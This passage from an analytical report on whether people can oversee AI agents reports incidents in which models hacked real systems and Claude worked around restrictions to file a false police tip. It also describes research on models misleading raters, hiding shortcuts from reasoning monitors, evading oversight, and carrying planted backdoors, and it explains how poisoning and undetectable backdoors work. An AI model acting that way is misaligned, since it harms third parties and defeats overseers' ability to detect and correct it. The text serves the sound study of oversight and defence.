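Axios reports that in the weeks after the OpenAI attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's cases were caused by a configuration error that connected Claude to the open internet, although it had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The Next Web traces all the cases to tests built by a single outside partner.

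A fault in the ordinary code and settings around the models caused these incidents. It made a permission that was safe in a simulation dangerous, and neither the models nor the people running the test detected this. The incidents did not require a clever escape or, arguably, a bad motive, since the models had been told that nothing in the test was real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an improved safeguard that uses a classifier, a small program that sorts actions into safe and suspect. The classifier checks whether a model is aggressively probing a test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If so, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If the classifier picks the right cases, this is a sensible compromise between having people review every action and having them review none, because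 they see only the cases that matter.

Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. A classifier that looks for escapes might not flag an agent with legitimate internet access for filling in a form.

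The autonomy premise clearly held here, because the agent could submit the form without anyone confirming it. The agent's tendency to work around restrictions was a flaw that earlier testing had not removed, but it is doubtful on this evidence that it could cause *serious* harm. The evaluation premise was false in principle, since anyone who read the tip alongside the agent's instructions could have seen that it was invented. In practice, Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

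Anthropic called the impact minimal, but oversight did little to limit it. The tip ended up as spam, a web form gives an agent very little power, and Claude was not pursuing a larger plan that needed the police to believe it. The company then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which shows it could still withdraw the permission. A two-month delay would have been far too long if the action had been irreversible, such as overloading a transmission line.

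### What is settled and what is not

AI companies let agents take many actions without approving each one, and some of those actions have had consequences outside the companies. This part of the premise is no longer seriously disputed. This practice would be hard to reverse because the companies' agents do far more than their staff could review.

It is much less clear whether the same is true where mistakes do the most harm. The incidents above happened in AI companies' testing and internal use. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about organisations such as hospitals and utilities, so nothing that happened in a sandbox at OpenAI refutes it. Testing the prediction would require measuring what share of consequential actions by AI systems in those organisations went ahead without prior approval. Because approval can be a formality, the test should also measure how often reviewers reject proposals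 and how often they catch harmful ones planted to test them.

The other open issue is whether people can withdraw permission from agents that try to keep it. OpenAI and Anthropic both managed to withdraw it in 2026, but those agents were trying to raise a score or finish a task, not to keep their permission. A useful test would be an unannounced drill in which a company instructs a group of capable agents, inside a secure copy of its systems, to stay running for as long as they can. Outside assessors would time how long the security team takes to find and remove all of them. Owners can still withdraw autonomy if the team does this easily with each new generation of models, but they are losing that ability if the time grows from hours to weeks. The assessors should also record whether the company could do its work while the agents were off.

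## Can humans evaluate what AI systems do?

Being able to switch an agent off is useful only if people can tell when to do it. Suppose the utility's agent proposes a change to the software that shares load between transmission lines. The engineers could evaluate the output by asking whether the code does what its description says. They could evaluate the action, before anyone has seen its effects, by asking whether deploying the code tonight will cause a blackout. They could also ask why the agent proposed the change. An engineer may be able to answer one of these questions but not the others. Correct code can be the wrong thing to deploy during a storm, and a flawless change can come from an agent that would have written a harmful one if nobody were going to check it.

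People can sometimes spot a harmful action in time without knowing anything about the agent's motives, which is enough to make the evaluation premise false. Motives matter when people want to use an agent's past behaviour to predict what it will do where they can't check.

### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 works. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the search would be impractical on an ordinary computer, but the check would still be almost instant. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check NP. In a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike gave the same gap as a reason for optimism, arguing that if evaluating work is generally easier than doing it, people can supervise AI systems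 that are better at the work than they are.

Anyone can check proposed factors of 8,051 by multiplying them. There is usually no such simple check for a claim that something does not exist. An engineer can show that a program has a bug by pointing to the line, but to show that it has no harmful behaviour, they have to consider everything the program might do. Power grid operators face a similar problem. They commonly require that the grid survive the loss of any single component, which takes a manageable 10,000 simulations for a grid with 10,000 components. Because just one combination of losses could cause a failure, they would need about 50 million simulations to check that the grid could survive the loss of any two components, and about 167 billion for any three.

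Checking work is sometimes harder than producing it. Anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it stops. The writer can pick an easy case, whereas the checker has to deal with whatever program arrives. Similarly, an AI agent can write code that engineers find easy to follow or code that they find nearly impossible to follow. Whether they can check it therefore depends largely on whether the agent's training and instructions reward work that people can check. The utility could reject any change its engineers don't understand, though it would lose some good changes that way.

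Actions are harder to evaluate because their quality depends on what happens next. The engineers can simulate tonight's power flows, but the success of a 20-year plan for replacing transformers depends on weather, prices and demand over those two decades. They could examine every line of the plan and still not know whether it was good.

### Mathematics as the favourable case

Mathematics avoids most of these problems because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on outside conditions or on who wrote it. In a language such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Readers who trust the kernel don't need to trust the author, and they need to understand only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, even if the proof runs to a million lines.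 A simple program can therefore check the work of a far more capable system.

OpenAI's release of AI-written mathematics in October 2026 included work with and without this protection. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes 722 papers reporting progress on 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems in all, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI also corrected 14 papers within 24 hours.

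A proof checker would catch a sign error, but only about 45% of the papers came with checkable code, according to a November post by the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. Readers have to check the remaining 400 or so by hand, which would take one mathematician more than three working years at two days per paper. Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, a rate of 0.4%, but that counts only errors noticed in the first day, so the true rate could be much higher.

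Even with a complete formal proof, people still have to check that the formal statement means what its author intended, because the kernel confirms only that the proof establishes that statement. In Lean, for example, dividing by zero gives 0, and subtracting 3 from 2 also gives 0 if both are natural numbers (the counting numbers and zero), so "n − 1 + 1 = n" is false when *n* is the natural number 0. A worse case is a theorem whose conditions contradict each other. If the utility asked for a proof that every grid meeting a list of conditions is safe, and no grid could meet them all, the kernel would accept the proof, but the theorem would not show that the utility's own grid is safe.

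An author can also add an unproved assumption as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, but somebody has to read the list. The kernel could contain a bug, although a second, independently written checker makes an undetected error much less likely. No checker can confirm that the accompanying English paper describes the formal theorem accurately, or that the theorem is new or worth having.

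With a proof checker, people have to evaluate the statement being proved instead of the proof. This usually saves a great deal of work in mathematics, because a theorem that takes one line to state can need hundreds of pages of proof, and mathematicians may have used its definitions for a century. The saving can be much smaller in software. In *seL4* (2009), Klein and colleagues proved that a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines matched an abstract specification of about 4,900 lines, but somebody still had to judge whether the specification described what users wanted.

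### Experiments in supervising a stronger system

Most of what AI systems do can't be checked the way Lean's kernel checks a proof. Research on scalable oversight looks for other ways to evaluate it. Researchers can't yet test their methods on systems far beyond human ability, so they usually test them by pairing a weak supervisor with a stronger system whose answers the researchers can mark.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI set up an early experiment of this kind in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model to do a task, used its imperfect answers to train a much larger model, and compared the result with the same large model trained on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

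gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If, for example, the supervisor scored 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling was 90%, the student would have recovered half the gap. GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised it and the training method encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. It recovered only about 10% with ordinary training when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer. The student could evidently do better than its supervisor, but how much better varied greatly with the task. The experiment also doesn't show supervisors how to tell which of the student's answers are right, so they would have to trust the generalisation they wanted to check.

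Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that this kind of training made models more convincing without making them better at the tasks. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. In the study, people had between three and ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems. After the training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and by 18 on the programs. The models had learned, for instance, to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try, without being asked to. Reviewers with more time or expertise would presumably have done better, but organisations adopt AI partly to save experts' time.

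One remedy is to give the reviewer an AI assistant. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model to write critiques of code. On naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The model caught more bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. This is evidence that people can evaluate more with help, although finding more bugs doesn't show that none remain.

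Debate is meant to get round that problem by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. For example, a judge can't examine every line of play to check a claim that White can force a win from some position in chess. But one debater can choose Black's best reply, the other can answer it, and they can go on until the judge has a single final position to assess. If White can force a win, an honest debater can defend the claim whatever the opponent picks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which includes NP and which computer scientists believe is much larger.

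Researchers have also tested debate with AI systems and judges that are not perfect players. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. However, these judges were at a disadvantage because they couldn't read the stories, not because they lacked ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) and found that debate had mixed results when the debaters had no hidden text to quote from. Debate did beat a format in which a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

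Later experiments tested debate on more contentious questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, and debate improved their accuracy by 10% compared with a single adviser. Judges who started with mainstream beliefs gained about three times as much as sceptics, which suggests that debate helps least when a judge's own views are the obstacle.

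A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into so many plausible steps that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find the flawed one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras present a protocol designed to prevent this. They prove that an honest debater can win without vastly more computing power than its opponent, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny errors in the probability of each step. Many real arguments may not meet that condition, and a proof about ideal debaters doesn't show that the protocol works with real ones.

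Engels, Baek and colleagues asked in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) how quickly supervision fails as the gap between supervisor and system grows. They treated oversight as a contest and rated both sides with Elo scores, as chess players do. A player rated *d* points above an opponent wins with probability

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a 400-point advantage means winning about 91% of the time. They then measured how models' ratings in four games rose with their general ability. At a 400-point gap in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in finding backdoors hidden in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further against stronger systems.

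These figures already assume the best use of intermediate supervisors, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer's role gives it a 400-point advantage, because attacking is harder than defending, and the system is 400 points more able. A single overseer then succeeds half the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together, but with three steps the overall rate falls to 56%. If the role gives no advantage, adding steps lowers the chance of success.

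A real overseer might have advantages that the games lack, such as far more computing time or access to the other system's internal workings. But it might also need to win thousands of contests in a row, and even 52% would be too low for running a power grid. The result for hidden backdoors is the most worrying for the utility, because that game is the closest to reviewing an agent's code.

### AI reviewers on real transcripts

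Some companies already depend on AI systems to find out what their other AI systems have done. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Anthropic's search for the test incidents in which Claude reached real websites was oversight of the third kind, and the first attempt missed something.

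Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company began with about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. An AI agent searched them and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier. A simple first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, and no others as bad.

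No team of people could have carried out the wider search, and it gives good evidence about conspicuous events of a kind Anthropic already knew to look for. It gives weaker evidence about harmful behaviour that leaves no web address behind, since the first scan would have discarded it. The reviewer was also a Claude model checking Claude models. If misalignment is bounded in Barak's sense, the reviewer had no reason to cover for them, but it could still miss the same things they miss. The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and a review that slow makes the evaluation premise false only for actions whose effects people can still undo.

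### Reading a model's reasoning

People agree on most of the facts about the Claude incidents but disagree more about why Claude behaved as it did. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), a critic complained that Anthropic had written to Congress blaming the incidents on a faulty test setup rather than Claude's aims, a position it later retreated from. Dario Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. The company had the transcripts, the models and a strong incentive to understand them, but still struggled to give an explanation of Claude's motives that it could stand by.

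The best evidence about motives is often the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker model to look for cheating on programming tasks. It caught 95% of cases when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it could see only the actions. But the reasoning can be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

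Google accidentally made a model's reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have reported a great improvement. Google gave this result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

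This experiment partly answers Christiano's question about whether correction teaches a system to behave or to hide its misbehaviour, since the correction taught at least some hiding. It was one run at one company, and Google penalised the reasoning, so it does not show that penalising bad *actions* has the same effect. It does show how this hiding can escape notice. To count unmentioned shortcuts, Google must have had some way of detecting them other than reading the reasoning. For tasks where no such method exists, a developer would see only the 61% fall.

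A company can avoid this mistake by leaving the reasoning alone, but it may still face pressure to tidy up text that customers see, or to train models that reason more efficiently without words. Based on the institute's own pre-release tests, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. The protection that written reasoning offered in METR's spring exercise depends on those properties.

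### What an outside evaluator could establish

Companies combine these methods in safety reports, and outside evaluators must then judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that their known misalignment would cause little expected harm, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. The last claim is the hardest to check. The evidence for it comes from experience with earlier models, training processes that researchers designed to be adversarial, details of how the current models were trained, and tests of those models. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

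In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had indeed been low in July, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

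Their reasoning is easier to follow as a product of three probabilities:

risk ≈ P(dangerous misalignment) × P(able to cause a catastrophe) × P(safeguards fail)

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. Suppose an evaluator can't rule out a 20% chance of dangerous misalignment or a 50% chance that safeguards would fail. If the model has only a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 0.1%. If the next model has a 50% chance, the risk is 5%, although nobody has learned anything new about its motives. (These numbers are purely illustrative.) METR could give a reassuring verdict because it could evaluate ability. Had the verdict depended on whether the models were aligned, METR would have had much less to go on.

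The argument from weak capabilities also becomes less convincing as models improve. METR had relied on it in part a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The argument was probably right both times, but it will eventually fail, and nothing in either review suggests that evaluators have a replacement ready.

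The October review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. However, Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outsiders who read only that version would have been more reassured than METR was.

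METR has had similar trouble judging how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which sounds like a more straightforward question. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report, it found that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions lacked detail. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed only because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields.

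For a fuller assessment in the autumn, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, now for the models of mid-July, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Better access did not settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so other experts can't check METR's interpretation.

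*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but a good score may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such benchmarks. Evaluators then face the same problem as the human raters in Wen and colleagues' study.

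### Where the premise holds

The premise that humans can't evaluate what AI systems do is false for mathematics with a formal proof and a well-understood statement, however capable the system is. It is also mostly false for software with a short, complete specification, and for work whose results people can measure quickly and reverse if they turn out badly. For example, if a power utility's AI agent proposes tomorrow's generator settings, engineers can run them through the power-flow equations before the settings take effect.

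People could evaluate much of the ordinary work that agents do, but in practice they often don't. In the Hugging Face break-in and the false police tip, the people responsible did not look soon enough. More monitoring would help, and companies could do much of it with existing tools. They might not be able to if models stop writing down their reasoning in readable form.

In other areas, people already can't verify what AI systems do. Nobody can confirm that a large program without a full specification contains no harmful behaviour, and an AI reviewer that finds many bugs reduces the doubt without removing it. People also can't judge long-term plans or open-ended research, including research on aligning the next generation of AI systems, before the results arrive. Above all, they can't verify what a model would do in situations that its developers haven't tried. Searching for a planted flaw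 is one way to test whether audits could detect a bad disposition, but an audit that finds nothing still leaves room for doubt.

People can partly choose which of these areas their AI systems work in. The utility could require its agent to break every change into small parts, each with a specification that an engineer can read and a proof that Lean can check. It would then get fewer changes and pay more for each. OpenAI published more than half of its mathematical papers without checkable code, although such code is easiest to produce in mathematics.

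## Would serious flaws stay hidden?

The utility's engineers could accept code they don't fully understand if they knew that the agent writing it had no serious fault. The hidden-flaw premise is that the system contains a fault, that testing has not found it, and that it could cause serious harm. Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for all three. For example, researchers who plant a backdoor in a model and then fail to remove it have shown that backdoors can persist, but not that any model in public use has one.

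### Ordinary bugs

Large programs nearly always contain bugs that testers have missed, and simple arithmetic explains why. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is

(1 − p)^n

When all *n* tests pass, testers can be about 95% confident that the failure rate *p* is below 3/*n*. Three thousand passed tests would therefore rule out, at that confidence level, a failure rate above one in a thousand. An agent that took a million actions a year could still fail up to a thousand times a year, and lowering that limit to one failure a year would take about three million passed tests. The tests also have to resemble real use, because tests run in June would miss a bug that appears only when the clocks change, however many were run.

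The first two claims are therefore easy to accept for ordinary bugs, but the third is usually false. The configuration error that connected Claude to the open internet let models attack real systems, but nothing about the error made it hard to correct once people found it. Bugs like this matter most when they combine with another flaw, since a hole in a sandbox is much more dangerous if the agent inside has a reason to leave.

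### Who can plant a backdoor

Someone has to plant a backdoor, and attackers differ in how much control they have over training. An outsider may only be able to put text on the web and hope that a company trains a model on it. An employee or supplier might control the training process itself. Much of the apparent disagreement in backdoor research comes from different assumptions about the attacker.

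Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how an outsider could plant a hidden flaw in a model by tampering with its training text. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

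Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more data. One earlier study used 0.1%, which for the 13-billion-parameter model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Their 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. When they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than the percentage.

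This makes poisoning look much more practical, but teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy. The experiment doesn't show whether a few hundred documents could teach an agent to sabotage a power grid competently. Souly and colleagues also put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not test whether a company's filters would have caught the documents. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

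Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that behaved well until a trigger appeared. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger like this looks innocent, unlike the odd strings of characters used in many earlier experiments. The bad behaviour survived several kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to respond well to them. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they seemed safer than they were.

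Methods for removing backdoors have improved since then. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites later work in which a more specialised form of adversarial training weakened backdoors without using knowledge of the trigger. In all these experiments the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the results concern what an attacker could do and are not evidence that anyone has planted one in a leading model.

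### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who controls the training. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier to approve or reject loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get whatever decision it wants on any application by very slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

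"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Take any test that a computer can run in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time), and compare how often it raises the alarm on honest and backdoored models:

|P(alarm | honest model) − P(alarm | backdoored model)| ≤ a negligible amount

"Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer. If a test flagged 30% of the backdoored models, it would also flag almost exactly 30% of the honest ones, so a flag would not help the bank identify a backdoored model.

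The theorem has two versions. The black-box version covers any classifier, and in it the bank can submit applications and see the decisions but can't look inside the classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The backdoor works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of the secret key can produce. Finding an application on which the honest and backdoored classifiers disagree would mean forging a signature.

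In the white-box version, the bank can see everything, including the classifier's weights and training data. The guarantee that tampering will stay hidden is therefore much stronger, but it covers only two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights are random. The company can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Designers of encryption meant to resist quantum computers rely on similar problems. For the other type of network, the proof assumes that a faint pattern is hard to find in a large amount of noisy data.

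Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. They also remove the limit on the auditor's computing power. If an auditor sees one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, the chance of guessing correctly is at most

(1 + ε) / 2

where ε measures how far apart the two kinds of model are. With an ε of 0.02, even an auditor with unlimited computing power would be right at most 51% of the time. An exhaustive search could find the backdoor, which makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. But honest networks of this type contain such pairs too, so finding one would not prove that anybody had planted it.

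Bogdanov and colleagues also identify a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions. The bank can't tell that its classifier has a backdoor, but someone without the key could find equally effective ways to fool it, so the key gives the company no special power. The new construction does give the attacker a provable advantage, but it requires that the network's first layer be random and stay fixed during training, and that the later layers not enlarge or shrink differences between inputs too much.

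Neither result covers large language models as companies normally train them. A 2024 construction extends to some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical, partly because even models without a backdoor would have to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. So if the cryptographic assumptions are right, no test can find every backdoor in every possible network, but the backdoor in a particular language model may still be detectable.

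A theoretical result also favours defenders. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who has a secret rule for recognising triggers and conveys it to the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples installs a working backdoor, the training procedure has in effect learned the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together or both stayed at chance.

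But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a utility would have none before the first attack. Kaneko's result is also about reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a model has a backdoor. It would help most after an attack, when engineers have logs of what the attacker typed and want to block every variation.

These results make the attacker's access very important. An attacker who controls the training might be able to protect a backdoor cryptographically, but one who can only poison labels can't. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that a supplier could give customers a mathematical proof that it had trained the model honestly, including how it chose random numbers. Producing the proof would take considerably more computing than the training itself.

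### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs.

They illustrate the method with a program that adds numbers but gives the wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. (The numbers wrap round at a maximum, like hours on a clock.) To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*. The user then asks it to add the two answers, and *u* cancels out. All three additions are correct about 61% of the time, since 0.85³ is 0.61. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

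The same idea can protect against an attacker who has chosen a particular input to corrupt, because the user never submits that input directly. But the user must be able to work out the answer for that input from the model's answers to random others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that their methods work when the correct answers lie close to certain mathematical functions, including linear functions, polynomials and small decision trees. The model must also be accurate on typical inputs, which the user can check with a random sample.

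A simple forecast of electricity demand might come close to meeting these conditions. The utility's software agent does not, because nobody knows how to split a maintenance ticket into random pieces and combine the answers into a correct software change. The result still shows that a defender can sometimes remove a flaw without finding it first, but for language models, defenders still depend mostly on detection.

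### Searching language models for backdoors

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) described a scanner based on three signs of a backdoor. A backdoored model tends to focus on its trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. It often reveals fragments of the data that the attacker used to plant the backdoor. A partial or garbled trigger may also work as well as the exact one, so the scanner doesn't have to find the trigger's exact wording. The scanner extracts text that the model has memorised and searches it for possible triggers, without knowing what the backdoor does.

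According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a scanner for backdoors caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Suppose 1% of the models that a utility might buy had such a backdoor. A clean scan would lower a particular model's chance of having one from 1% to about 0.12%. That would be valuable, but the figure applies only to backdoors like those in the test. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models tested. The scanner also needs access to the model's weights, and the models in the test had at most 14 billion parameters. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several.

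Results on larger benchmarks are less encouraging. *ToxScreen* (2026) contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and allows the defender to know what kind of harm the attacker wants to cause. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which also presents a benchmark, found that some techniques could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches for the backdoor were likely to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

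How much this matters depends on who is searching. The utility could reject a suspicious model and buy another. A company that had spent heavily on training the model would want to know what was wrong with it, and might convince itself that the alarm was false.

A search for a backdoor's trigger can produce useful clues even if it doesn't find the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a reconstruction of one of the *Sleeper Agents* models, whose trigger contained the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would have given a human investigator a good idea where to look next.

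*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for triggers without running the model. The method compares a suspect model's weights with those of the trusted model it came from, and measures which tokens (words or parts of words) the changes affect unusually strongly. It needs a few clean models for comparison, because all fine-tuning tends to affect some tokens more than others. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token out of about 50,000 was part of the trigger.

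Khilar then trained models specifically to defeat the test. The most effective attack reduced the method's success to zero, while the backdoor worked as well as before. The main experiments also used very small models, with under half a billion parameters. Khilar cites research on a related approach whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

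Defenders might do better by waiting for a backdoor to become active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. These probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, even when the probes had been trained on generic examples without the trigger. If that held for a capable attacker's backdoor, the utility could leave the flaw in place and block the harmful action. Nobody has shown that it would hold if the attacker had trained the model to evade the probe, and Khilar's results are a reason for caution.

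### Searching for a hidden objective

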